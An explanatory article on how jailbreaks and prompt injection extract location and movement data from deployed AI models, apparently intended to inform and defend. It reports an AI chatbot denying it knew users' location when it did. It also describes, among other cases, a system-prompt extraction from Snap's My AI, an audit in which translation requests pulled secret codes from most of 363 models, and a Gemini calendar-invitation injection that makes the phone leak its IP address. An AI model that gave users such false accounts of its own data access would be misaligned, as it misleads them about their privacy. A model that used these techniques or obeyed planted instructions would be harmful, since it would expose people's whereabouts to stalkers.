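# Jailbreaks and prompt injection that extract location and movement data from deployed AI models

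## Where assistants hold location data, and the kinds of attack

A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets an AI model to do something its safety rules forbid. A prompt injection is text that overrides the instructions a model should follow. The user may type it, or it may be in a web page or email that the model reads. Since chatbots reached the wider public in late 2022, people have used both for many purposes, including finding out where someone is, lives, or will be at a given time.

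Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini usually receive at least a rough position for the user. Many can also open the user's calendar or photo library, and nearly all can search the web. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers and reporters extracted location data from a series of deployed products. The kinds of data varied widely. Coarse location identifies a place to roughly the level of a city or district, and is often estimated from an IP address. Precise location is a street address or a pair of coordinates. Movement data is a record of places with times, past or planned, so it includes next week's calendar as well as a GPS trace.

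### How an assistant is put together

Every assistant is built around a language model, a program trained to continue text. The model on its own holds no information about the current user. The company that runs the product, called the operator, supplies a system prompt, which is a set of instructions and data placed before the conversation and usually hidden from the user. The software around the model then adds the conversation so far and anything else the request requires. All the text the model reads before it answers is called its context.

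Most assistants also have tools, which are functions the model can call, such as opening a URL, reading a calendar or sending a message. A model that carries out a task by calling tools over several steps is an agent. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how Google's Gemini used agents in early 2025. A central model planned a series of tasks from the user's request and passed them to agents for Gmail, Calendar, Drive or Google Home, each with its own tools. Short-term memory held the current conversation, and long-term memory held facts the user had asked Gemini to save, along with material from the user's files, emails and meetings.

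When a user asks what is on their calendar tomorrow, the software combines the system prompt, the saved facts and the question, and the model outputs a call to the calendar tool. The software runs the call, adds the returned entries to the context and runs the model again, which then outputs an answer. The entries are part of the same text sequence as everything else, so the sender of an invitation can put text of their choice into that sequence through the invitation's title.

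*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) represents a model's processing of its input as $F(p \,||\, d)$, where $F$ is the model, $p$ is the developer's prompt, $d$ is data from outside, and the bars mean that the software joins the two strings end to end. Joining them does not keep instructions out of $d$.

Developers use markers to show the model where the system prompt ends, where the user's message begins and which passage came back from a tool. These markers give the model a rudimentary record of each passage's source, or provenance. Companies also specify how the model should rank the sources. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" in which each instruction has an authority level and the higher level wins a conflict. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections, combines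 several vendors' documents into one ranking. The trainer's hard rules come first, followed by the provider's system prompt, the operator's prompt and the user's message. Tool outputs, web pages, uploaded files and automatically extracted memories come last and have no authority.

That ladder describes how models ought to behave. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) points out that the labels are conventions, because the model gets one stream of text and has to infer which parts carry authority. Training a model to rank instructions improves its behaviour but does not enforce a separation between instructions and other text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. A database can take a user's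 input through a "parameterised query", after which the database engine will never treat that input as a command. A language model has no equivalent, according to David C, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". Delimiters, role labels and written warnings are still good engineering practice, but they "do not create a hard security boundary", according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

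*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives direct evidence that writing style can determine which role a model assigns to text, with role labels having little effect. The researchers built a classifier that estimates this role from the model's internal activations. They trained it on ordinary web passages, wrapping the same wording in different role labels so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. They then tested it on a short conversation about gardening, using the open model gpt-oss-20b. Passages of the model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning when correctly labelled and 83% with all labels removed. When the researchers labelled the entire conversation as user text, the reasoning passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

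Ye and colleagues inserted forged "reasoning" into requests to six models that almost never failed standard safety tests, and the forgery succeeded 61% of the time. When a second model reworded the same arguments in a different style, success fell to 10%. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most. These results suggest that if a line in a calendar entry sounds like a request from the user, an assistant can act on it as one.

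David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a component that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. An assistant with permission to read a phone's position fits this description rather well.

### The places where location data sits

Location data can enter an assistant's answers from six places. They differ in precision, and also in who has a motive to attack.

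| Where the data sits | How precise it is | Who the attacker is |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt metadata: details the software attaches to a request | Usually coarse (country, city or district); precise if the user shares the device's location | The user, who gets hidden context disclosed; or a third party acting through content the assistant reads |
| Saved memory | As precise as what the user once mentioned: often a home city, sometimes an address or a routine | A third party acting through the user's assistant |
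| Calendar and phone tools | Precise and dated: meeting places, bookings, a live position | A third party acting through the user's assistant |
| Photographs | Anything from a country to exact coordinates, depending on the file and the scene | The user, against whoever took the picture or appears in it |
| The searchable web | Often a street address, not always a current one | The user, against a named person |
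| Training data | As precise as the original records, which may include times | Anyone who can query the model, against the people in the data |

The data in the first three rows is about the user, who is the potential victim unless they are also the attacker. The data in the last three rows is about people who may never have used the assistant, so their privacy settings don't protect them.

Metadata is the least noticeable of the six. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may estimate a user's country, state or city from the internet (IP) address. Sharing the device's own position is optional and off by default, and phone users may be able to share only an approximate position. ChatGPT may turn a question about good restaurants "near me" into a search query that names the estimated city, which OpenAI sends to an outside search provider. OpenAI withholds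 the IP address and account details from the provider. According to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, when a request reaches ChatGPT through Apple's software, Apple hides the IP address but passes on the time zone, the country and a general region matched to the address.

Google collects location from everyone who uses Gemini. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying explanations, as of August 2026, Gemini by default uses the general area of the user's IP address or the home and work addresses in their Google account. It needs permission to use the device's precise location, but may also receive that location from another Google service, such as Maps, even when the precise setting in the Google app is off. Before storing a location with the user's activity, Google broadens it to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users.

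The coarsening applies to the stored location field, not to the conversation itself. An answer from Gemini that names the user's city may stay in the saved chats, which Google deletes after 18 months unless the user changes the setting. Nearby places that ChatGPT mentions in an answer stay in the chat history until the user deletes them. Through memory, ChatGPT may also add San Francisco to later searches if a user has once mentioned living there, and Gemini can draw on past chats similarly. A passing remark can then enter the context of unrelated conversations, including ones in which the assistant is reading a stranger's web page.

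Tools hold the most revealing data about the user. Gemini's connected apps can supply emails, files, events, photos and videos. Nassi and colleagues graded the harm of attacks on Gemini users, rating learning a victim's town or neighbourhood as a "moderate" loss of privacy and stealing calendar events as "severe". That ordering seems right, because an appointment gives a place and time at which to find someone, while a neighbourhood gives only a rough current location.

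Photographs, the web and training data raise a different problem, because the assistant's ordinary abilities produce the answer. Many phone cameras write coordinates into the image file. If these are missing, a model may still identify the place from street signs, buildings and vegetation. A model with web search can gather scattered public records about a named person into one reply. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) treats locating individuals from open sources as part of a separate risk category. Training data can include addresses from web pages. Transport planners and phone companies also train models on people's journeys to predict where they will go next.

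### Why a record of movements is sensitive

A list of places and times can point to one person even with the name removed. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied fifteen months of mobile phone records covering one and a half million people. The records showed each person's position only by the hour and only to the area the nearest antenna served. Four place-and-time points singled out 95% of the people.

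They then made the data coarser in space and time and found that this uniqueness falls roughly as the 1/10 power of the resolution. Data ten times coarser keeps $10^{-1/10} \approx 0.79$ of the original uniqueness, a loss of only about a fifth. Rounding locations to a larger area is a common privacy measure that works well enough for a single location but gives little protection to a long series of them.

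Critics replied that one and a half million people is a small population, and that far more people would look alike in a national dataset. One estimate put the share of unique people in a dataset of about 20 million at around 1%. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this objection on three months of records from a million people. Extrapolating with a statistical model, they estimated that four points would single out 93% of people among 60 million. That figure depends on the model, but without it they could still derive a lower bound of 22% with four points and 87% with five, both well above 1%. They also showed that the critics' method always returns the lowest estimate the data allows.

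Even if a person's trace is unique in a dataset, an attacker needs four known points about that person to identify it. An assistant is a convenient source, since a week of calendar entries can easily contain four. Anyone who also holds an "anonymous" set of phone traces could match the entries to one trace and see the rest of that person's movements. Farzanehfar and colleagues note, citing earlier research, that such traces can reveal where people live and work, when they sleep, who their friends are and roughly what they earn.

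### Jailbreak, injection and extraction

Prompt injection is direct when the user types text that overrides the operator's instructions. It is indirect when the overriding text is in content the model reads for the user, such as a web page or a calendar invitation. The author of that text may never have used the assistant. Nassi and colleagues describe the user as the attacker in the direct case and the victim in the indirect case.

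System-prompt extraction means getting a model to disclose its system prompt or data in it. It is one possible goal of a direct injection, and it matters here because some operators put the user's location in the system prompt. Exfiltration means moving private data from the assistant to a party who should not have it. Users who extract their own city from a hidden prompt have not exfiltrated it, because no one else receives it, but they have shown that the model can be made to disclose data the operator told it to hide.

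Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, who audited 363 models for vulnerability to prompt injection, adapt a formal definition from earlier work. The model has an original task $t_o$, and somebody else wants it to carry out a different task $t_i$. The injection succeeds if the model completes $t_i$ instead of $t_o$.

Their example is a service that summarises books. Its system prompt sets the task $t_o$, summarising, and a user types a request for a red berry cheesecake recipe, which is $t_i$. The injection succeeds if the service returns a recipe instead of a summary, even though the recipe is harmless and breaks no safety rule. The injection becomes indirect if the request is hidden in the book itself. A reader who uploads the book and asks for a summary then gets the recipe, so the victim is the reader, who wanted $t_o$. The attack has the same structure if the hidden request is "state the user's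 home city".

Damianakis and Psounis give a fuller version that allows for chance, since a model may answer the same text differently from one run to the next. They write the context as $C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$, for system prompt, user message and outside data. The attacker inserts a text $x$ into $u$ for a direct injection, or into some part of $d$ for an indirect one. The model returns a response $R$, and a fixed test, JUDGE, decides whether $R$ meets the attacker's objective $O$. The attacker looks for the text that comes closest to

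$$\sup_{x}\ \Pr\big[\mathrm{JUDGE}(R, O) = \mathrm{True}\big],$$

the highest probability of success that any text could reach. Experiments report something more modest, the attack success rate: the share of attempts in which the attacker's stated goal was reached. It covers only the texts the experimenters tried. A low rate can mean that the model is robust or that nobody tried very hard, which is why the better studies use adaptive attacks, meaning attacks that the attacker revises in the light of the defence they face.

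Researchers disagree on how jailbreaks and injections relate. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues treat jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. Ye and colleagues treat chat jailbreaking as the broader category and count only some jailbreaks as injections. Damianakis and Psounis hold that the two overlap but neither contains the other. In their view, a jailbreak attacks the model's safety training, while an injection overrides an operator's or user's instructions and so can't occur without such instructions.

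The last account is the most useful one for location data because it shows which protection each attack has to get past. A user who asks for a private person's home address has to get past the model's safety training, if it has any that covers the case. An attacker who writes instructions in an invitation, telling the assistant to look up the next meeting and open a web page, is requesting two routine actions, so even a model that is very good at refusing harmful requests may carry them out.

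### Techniques

The table below sets out the techniques that recur in the literature, with the weakness each one relies on.

| Technique | What the attacker supplies | Weakness it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Persona and fiction | A role, story or game in which the request seems to belong | Compliance depends on the situation the text sets up, and models are skilled at role play |
| Claimed authority | A statement that the writer is a developer, an official or the account holder, or formatting that imitates a trusted channel | The model cannot check who wrote a passage and goes by wording and format |
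| Persuasion | Reasons to comply: urgency, sympathy, a worthy purpose | Training for helpfulness, and the habits of social pressure in human writing |
| Dictated form of answer | Rules about how the reply must begin or what it may not contain | A reply that has started to comply tends to go on complying |
| Encoding and translation | The request in a cipher, in pieces or in another language | Filters and safety training cover mostly plain, familiar text; the model's abilities reach further |
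| Gradual multi-turn requests | A series of mild questions, each a small step past the last | Each message looks harmless alone, and earlier answers make the next one seem consistent |
| Automated search | Software, often a second model, that writes and tests variants until one works | Attempts are cheap, and safeguards are weakest on wording unlike their training examples |
| Planted content | Instructions in a web page, email, invitation or file | No firm separation between instructions and data |
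| Delayed triggers | Planted instructions that take effect only after a later event, such as an ordinary reply from the user | Text persists in context or memory after the first check on it, and the user's reply can pass for consent |
| Image or audio carriers | Instructions shown in a picture or spoken in a recording | Text filters may miss them, and safety training on images and sound is often thinner |

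The rows describe three different aspects of an attack. Persona, authority, persuasion, dictated form and encoding concern how the attacker builds the text. Automated search is a way of finding it. Planting, delay, the carrier and the spreading of a request over several turns concern how and when it arrives. Damianakis and Psounis separate these aspects and classify attacks only by how the text is built. Because construction is separate from delivery, an attacker can put wording that worked in a chat window into a calendar invitation unchanged.

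Real attacks often combine techniques. Damianakis and Psounis sorted attack constructions into six classes and labelled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen public benchmarks. The median template combined two classes, and 38.3% used only one. About 2% of the distinct entries to two public attack competitions in their collection reached their objective. Even that low success rate leaves defenders at risk, because software can easily produce thousands of entries.

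Jailbreak techniques also become less effective over time. When Hussain tested ChatGPT in the spring of 2026, it often refused the stock phrases that had circulated on forums for years, such as those announcing a special developer mode. Persuasion may remain effective for longer. Hussain cites earlier work in which appeals to emotion, authority and logic raised success rates considerably, and stronger models were sometimes more susceptible than weaker ones.

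### Two causes of jailbreaks

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the explanation of why jailbreaks work that later papers cite most often. It defines a restricted behaviour as one that a model's safety training teaches it to avoid, such as leaking personally identifiable information. The attacker starts with a prompt $P$ that asks for such behaviour and submits an altered prompt $P'$ instead. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to $P$. The paper proposes two reasons why this works.

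Wei and colleagues call the first of these "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker writes a prompt that makes the model choose between a restricted answer and a reply that its training in prediction and instruction-following heavily penalises. One version tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful, innocuous phrase. The model complies because training rewards following harmless instructions. In the text the model learned from, a refusal almost never follows such a phrase, so the most likely continuation is the forbidden answer. To check that the phrase itself caused this, the researchers replaced it with a plain greeting, and GPT-4 stopped producing the restricted material. A second version forbids the words models usually use to refuse. When the researchers reversed those rules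 so that the prompt invited apologies, the attack failed on every prompt in the set.

Wei and colleagues call the other cause mismatched generalisation. Models learn their abilities from an enormous and varied body of text but learn safety from a much smaller one, so they can understand some inputs that their safety training didn't cover. The researchers used Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned enough Base64 to follow encoded requests, but its safety training had probably never included one, so it answered without refusing. Rare languages, odd output formats and word substitutions can cause the same problem.

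The researchers tested attacks built on these ideas against GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, all now long out of date. The attacks succeeded on all 32 prompts taken from the developers' own safety testing, and on over 96% of prompts when the researchers added a larger set of 317. A response counted as a success if it was on topic, even if it was inaccurate, so these rates don't show how often an attack would extract a correct home address.

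Wei and colleagues' explanation has held up better than the attacks. They argued that larger models would still have competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what developers train for, and that scaling might worsen mismatched generalisation by adding abilities faster than safety training covers them. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies both causes to models that accept images. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) supports mismatched generalisation with compound attacks, which combine techniques the model can resist individually. The explanation is still a hypothesis, though a well-supported one. According to *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the specific reasons why safeguards fail "remain insufficiently understood".

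Location requests seem exposed both to conflicts between helpfulness and safety and to gaps in safety training. Reading a street sign in a holiday photograph and finding a business address are ordinary help. Restricted requests differ mainly in whose address it is and why the user wants it, and the model can learn this only from what the user types. A model's knowledge of places also extends to many languages and to images, where safety training may be thinner. Indirect injection requires neither such a conflict nor unusual encoding. An instruction in a calendar entry can succeed because the model can't reliably tell that the user did not write it.

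## Location in hidden instructions: Snapchat My AI, ChatGPT and an audit of 363 models

In April 2023 Snap began releasing My AI, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's language models, to all 750 million monthly users of Snapchat. Users soon posted screenshots in which My AI denied knowing their location and then told them where to find the nearest McDonald's. One set drew more than a million views on Twitter. Kahn and Robison (2023) tried the bot for Fortune magazine and got similar answers, which they reported in *Snap’s ‘My AI’ chatbot tells users it doesn’t know their location*.

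David An, a software developer and mathematics student at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, looked for the cause by extracting the system prompt. According to his account, *Adversarial AI and ChatGPT*, his first request for the hidden instructions produced nothing useful. Direct questions about location produced a polite denial however he worded them. A reworded request for the instructions then worked, and he got the rest a few lines at a time. The hidden text included the user's city and local time, and an instruction not to mention the location "unless it's particularly relevant to the dialogue".

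Kahn and Robison concluded that Snap seemed to have told the bot to deny having the data, but the line they quote only limits the model to bringing up the location when it is relevant, and a direct question about location ought to count as relevant. The denial may have come from the underlying model's training, since general chatbots often answer such questions with a stock statement that they can't see where the user is. An's extract isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

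Whatever the cause, users got a false answer about their privacy. Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told Fortune that the bot could not be lying, because lying requires intent. She still thought it reasonable to expect an accurate answer about privacy settings. Snap did disclose My AI's access to city-level location in its description of the bot, but few people would look there, and the bot denied it in chat.

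A Snap spokesperson first replied that My AI was experimental and could produce incorrect answers. On 26 April, Snap's *An Explainer* (2023) said that My AI collected no new location data and could access a user's location only if the user had already let Snapchat use it, a permission that is off by default. Snap had also updated the bot to make clear in its answers when it had the user's location. If a user withdrew permission, the change might take "a little time" to reach My AI. The Washington Times (2023) noted that Snap did not specify how long.

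The explainer also suggests that An had found only part of how My AI used location, because a city name alone would not identify the nearest restaurant. My AI could recommend places using what Snapchat knew from its map about the user's location and surroundings.

Researchers have also found instructions to use personal data quietly in other products. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, reviewed 3,249 instructions from the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products. One required the model never to reveal that it was using the user's information, and to work that information into its answers subtly. Roughly 40% of the products had at least one instruction that the reviewers judged to be against users' interests. That figure includes many kinds of problem, such as bots told to hide that they are AI, so it does not measure how many products conceal their use of location.

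### ChatGPT's conversation metadata

In November 2024, shortly after OpenAI introduced a search feature in ChatGPT, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) noticed that it gave him local results although he had never granted it access to his location. When he asked about the weather without naming a place, ChatGPT returned the forecast for a town in California. OpenAI's help page already described the use of IP addresses to estimate a general location.

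Willison pointed out that even if the model has no location when a conversation starts, search results may name the user's town. That text then stays in the context, where the model can use it in every later answer. A tool may therefore give the model the user's location even if the operator keeps it out of the system prompt.

Willison then asked ChatGPT for his IP address and got the right one. This made no sense to him, because the answer cited websites that show visitors their own address, and those sites would have shown OpenAI's servers the address of a data centre. He could not reproduce the result. Another user, Dominik Peters, asked for the metadata attached to his conversation, and the answer listed the date and time, his time zone, a town in France and a public IP address. Willison wrote that he never found out what was going on.

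The IP address is the most sensitive item on that list because anyone can look up its approximate location, and the internet provider can usually link it to a subscriber.

### Telling an extraction from an invention

Language models can write a convincing system prompt that no operator ever used, so a screenshot of "hidden instructions" proves little without further checks. Researchers have mostly relied on repetition. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) starts from the idea that if several different attacks return the same text, the model is less likely to have made it up. The researchers trained a second model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the true prompt each one contained, given the other extractions of the same prompt. If $P(e_i)$ is the estimate for extraction $e_i$, the attacker's best guess is the extraction with the highest value:

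$$g = e_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i P(e_i).$$

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a simpler score, the average of how similar the results were when they repeated one technique and how similar they were across different techniques. A score of at least 0.7 counted as a successful extraction, and all 41 commercial models they tested reached it. They could compare one result with the real text, because someone had recovered the prompt of a component of Anthropic's Claude Code from the published software. The two versions had a similarity of 0.94 in meaning, though the wording differed.

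A model can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong. In the same study, 26.8% of the models named the wrong company as their developer. A model that always makes the same mistake about itself could easily pass a consistency test. Willison was more trusting because, in his experience, models don't invent their system prompts. He said they are very good at repeating text from earlier in the same conversation.

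Users can check a location that a model reveals, because they know where they are. A match is stronger evidence when the model was less likely to have guessed the answer. A model could guess a large city from the user's language and time zone, but it could not plausibly guess an IP address, since the older and still common format allows about 4.3 billion of them. ChatGPT must therefore have received the IP address it correctly gave Willison, although the match doesn't show whether the address came through the system prompt or a tool. Users can also test the answer with a VPN, which routes traffic through another network and, according to OpenAI's help page, may change the location ChatGPT infers. If the city in the answer changes with the VPN, the model is very probably reading live data.

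An's extraction passes this kind of test reasonably well. The nearby restaurants were consistent with it, and Snap later confirmed that My AI could use location.

### What current products pass on

ChatGPT can now receive a more precise location than it could in 2024. OpenAI introduced optional sharing of the device's location in March 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Enables Location Sharing For More Localized Near Me Results* (2026). OpenAI says it does not store the precise location separately from the conversation and its context, and that it removes the location from maps kept in the chat history. Parents can turn the feature off for a teenager's account.

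Other companies may also receive much of what Peters saw. According to OpenAI's help page on connected apps, an app that ChatGPT uses may get the user's IP address, time-zone setting and approximate location, which can be as specific as an approximate latitude and longitude or a postal code. OpenAI does not send the IP address to search providers, so whether it is shared depends on which outside service handles the request. The help page on search explains how ChatGPT uses location but does not list the fields that the model itself receives. To find out, users still have to ask the model and judge whether its answer is accurate.

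DuckDuckGo tells users of its Duck.ai chatbot that it passes the date, their time zone and preferred units to the model provider. It adds their city only if they turn on a setting that is off by default. The system prompt of xAI's Grok, by contrast, has included the user's name and location.

### When a disclosure does harm

An and Peters each obtained only their own data, and the public learned something about how two popular products worked. Reading one's own metadata is close to an audit, even when the user has to get past an instruction to keep the prompt hidden. The main risk is careless publication, because a screenshot or shared link of the conversation shows the user's location to everyone who opens it.

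Attackers who extract the system prompt from their own account get only their own city. To get another person's city, they need an indirect injection and a way to receive the result, such as a web request that sends the data to a server they control. If an assistant allows both, location in the system prompt is unusually easy to steal, because it is already in the model's context and the injected instructions don't have to make the assistant open a calendar or ask the phone for its position.

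### Location that colours unrelated answers

Location metadata can also leak without an attacker, into text that the user asked for and may share with others. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) told five models a user's country and then gave them tasks unrelated to geography. When asked for a metaphor about time, a model that had been told the user was in Kiribati wrote about a tide rising there. Col and Chan call this "location leakage", meaning that the location affects the answer, even if no third party receives anything.

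In their main test, they paired each of 100 open-ended prompts with each of 193 countries, for 19,300 requests per condition. They put the country in a short user profile before the prompt, in the system prompt, or in both. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the country's name or one of the longer words in that name. The leak rate is $\lambda_0$ with no location supplied and $\lambda_c$ with one. A model that ignored irrelevant metadata would have $\lambda_c \approx \lambda_0 \approx 0$. In this test $\lambda_0$ was at most 0.04% for every model.

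| Model | Country in system prompt | Country in user profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 21.6% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 17.2% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.2% | 9.3% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 14.1% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 16.0% | 11.1% |

The system-prompt column is closest to what Snap did. The paper describes the highest rate, 31.7%, as 793 times the baseline, but that baseline consists of eight answers, so the percentages are more informative than the multiples. The 22.3% rate for Llama also looks doubtful, because it would require about 4,300 leaks in 19,300 answers and the paper lists 1,714.

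Searching only for the country's name misses some leaks, such as when one model set a car chase in Sydney for a user in Australia. Chance matches with words such as "united" seem rare, because the same search found almost nothing when the models had no location.

Col and Chan also tried replacing the country with the word "Unknown", in Llama only. They split the leak rate into two factors, one for the profile's format and one for the actual country:

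$$\lambda_c = \lambda_0 \cdot \alpha_{\text{struct}} \cdot \alpha_{\text{sem}}.$$

With the placeholder, the rate was 0.48% to 2.86%, depending on where the researchers put it. From this they calculated that the format alone multiplies leakage by 12 to 72. But they counted leaks differently in the two cases, which weakens the comparison. With the placeholder, a leak meant that the word "Unknown" appeared in the answer, whereas the baseline counted names of countries. An ordinary phrase such as "fear of the unknown" might therefore raise the placeholder rate but not the baseline.

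The examples are more convincing than the multiple because some answers referred to "Unknown locals" or a "kingdom of Unknown", so the model was treating the placeholder as the name of a place. An operator who wants a model to ignore location should probably delete the field instead of filling it with a dummy value. Training a model to ignore location may be harder. Col and Chan fine-tuned Llama and Qwen on examples that gave the same neutral answer for every country, and the leak rates barely changed.

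The study used only countries, but Snap and OpenAI supplied cities. A story or advertisement that mentions the writer's city would reveal more than one that mentions only the country. Nobody appears to have measured how often a city is revealed this way.

### The audit of 363 models

In November 2026, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues reported a much broader test of whether models hide what an operator tells them to hide. The models came from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models through one interface, and the list was fixed on 6 October. Each model got a system prompt containing a secret code of 16 random letters and digits and an order never to reveal it in any form.

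An AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, directed by a human researcher, then tried to extract the code. Software between the agent and the models removed the code from every reply before the agent saw it, so the agent could not learn the code from one model and use it on another. The researchers counted a model as captured once its reply contained the exact code. This avoids counting invented extractions, because 16 characters with 62 possibilities each give $62^{16} \approx 4.8 \times 10^{28}$ codes, too many for a model to produce the right one by chance.

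The agent captured 296 of the 363 models. Another 17 were "discarded" because the researchers could not test them, for example because they produced only audio or were no longer available. The remaining 50 are "pending", a label that suggests they were still waiting for a test. In fact they answered the agent's messages and never gave up the code, so they belong in the total:

$$\frac{296}{363} = 81.5\% \quad \text{of the whole list}, \qquad \frac{296}{346} = 85.5\% \quad \text{of the models tested}.$$

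The agent always worked on the models from which it had not yet extracted the code. It first asked them to translate the instructions into French, which revealed the code in 116 models, about a third of those it could test. Asking for a rewrite in simpler English worked on 67 more. Working alone for about five and a half hours, the agent extracted the code from another 59. The researcher then steered it through about 2,700 conversations with the most resistant models, which added only one more.

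Of the 300 captures, 170 (56.7%) used a language other than English. Without four models released after the researchers had fixed the list, the share is 166 of 296 (56.1%). French accounts for 119 of the captures, but the agent tried French first, so the easiest models were captured in French. The audit therefore can't show that French works better than any other language, and it may not show that language matters much at all. A request to translate the instructions treats them as a document to process, as does a request to simplify them in English, so either the change of language or the editing task could have produced the captures.

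The 50 models that did not reveal the code include many of the newest ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7. About half of the 50 came from OpenAI. Slightly older models from the same companies, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.5, did reveal it. The overall rate counts a small role-play model the same as one with hundreds of millions of users, so it overstates the risk for someone using a leading assistant. However, many products still use older and cheaper models, and users often can't tell which model they are using.

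Zoppi Serpa and colleagues caution that the random string captured in their test is not personal data, and that a model might guard a credit card number more strictly because it recognises what it is. A model might also guard location less strictly than the random string. The test prompt prohibited any disclosure, while Snap's allowed the model to mention the city when relevant, and there is little reason for a model to withhold a user's own city from that user.

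The authors also warn that extracting the code once doesn't show how often a model leaks it. They measured how many models gave up the code at least once, which a persistent attacker can achieve even against a model that rarely leaks. If a model leaks in 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak in 100 attempts is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. The 50 models that kept the code withstood these attempts but might not withstand others. The audit also left out tools and indirect injection, which an outsider would need to steal someone else's location.

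### Custom GPTs and OWASP's advice

Operators can make a model easier to attack by customizing it. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up with their own instructions and publish in OpenAI's store. For *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) used software to send these GPTs a set of attack prompts, one of which asked for their hidden instructions. The share that disclosed them was 92.20% according to the abstract and 92.90% according to the main text. None of the eight standard OpenAI models the researchers tested disclosed instructions in response to the same prompt.

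The study's headline figure of 14,904 custom GPTs needs correcting, because its category counts add up to only about 4,650 tested apps. Of those, 4,318 leaked, which matches the reported 92.90%. The researchers tested only 200 apps from each of two categories, which seems to account for most of the gap. The apps date from November 2023 to January 2024, so the result describes an early generation of products. Still, it suggests that if an amateur developer puts a customer's address in an app's instructions, a curious user will probably be able to read it.

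Instructing a model not to reveal its prompt helps very little. When Zheng and colleagues compared defences on four leading models, this instruction alone reduced the quality of extractions by 6.0%. A prompt that also described the known kinds of attack reduced it by 18.4%.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, advises developers to assume that the system prompt will leak. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* states that developers should not treat the prompt as a secret or a security control. They should keep passwords and other sensitive data in systems that the model can't access directly, and use ordinary software outside the model to control who may see or do what. In OWASP's view, the real danger comes from what developers have put in the prompt, or from relying on it to enforce their rules, rather than from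 the disclosure itself.

That advice works for a database password, which a model never needs to read. A user's city is harder to keep out, because the model can't recommend nearby restaurants without knowing roughly where the user is. But few questions depend on location, so an operator who attaches the city to every conversation exposes it needlessly in most of them.

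## Google Gemini in 2025: calendar invitations, search history and the browsing tool

In February 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair told Google that they could find a Gemini user's approximate location by sending that person a calendar invitation. This attack reveals someone else's location, whereas users who extracted their own metadata from ChatGPT learned only their own. In April, the security company Tenable reported two more weaknesses that could let Gemini send a user's saved location to a stranger. Google has since fixed all three.

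### The calendar invitation

Nassi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the victim's Gmail address and can send them a calendar invitation. The attacker needs no access to Google's systems and no expertise in attacking machine-learning models. The attacker puts the instructions in the event's title.

Google Calendar can add an event before the victim responds to the invitation. Depending on a setting, it adds invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds by email. The researchers expect most people to keep the default. The known-senders option gives little protection against people the victim knows, such as a boss or a spouse, the paper's two examples of who might want to locate a user. Google also warns that this option may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, which could deter some people from choosing it.

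The invitation has no effect until the victim asks Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini's calendar agent then fetches the entries, and the title of the attacker's invitation enters the model's context with them. The title contains an instruction to wait for an ordinary reply, such as "thanks", and then open a web address. When the victim thanks Gemini for the schedule, the model calls the agent that operates the phone, which opens the attacker's site in the phone's browser. The attacker's server records the phone's IP address, which the attacker can use to estimate the phone's location. In the demonstration, the visit also started a file download on the phone.

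The attacker only needs Gemini to make the phone visit a website, because a phone reveals its IP address to every site it visits. Gemini handles no location data in this attack, so denying it location permission would not protect users, and neither would Google's practice of coarsening stored locations.

The researchers ran every test on their own accounts and filmed the results, but they give no attack success rate. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis of such attacks, a question about the calendar can activate the planted instructions but isn't guaranteed to. The demonstration therefore proves the attack was possible on a live product but doesn't show how often it would have worked on a stranger.

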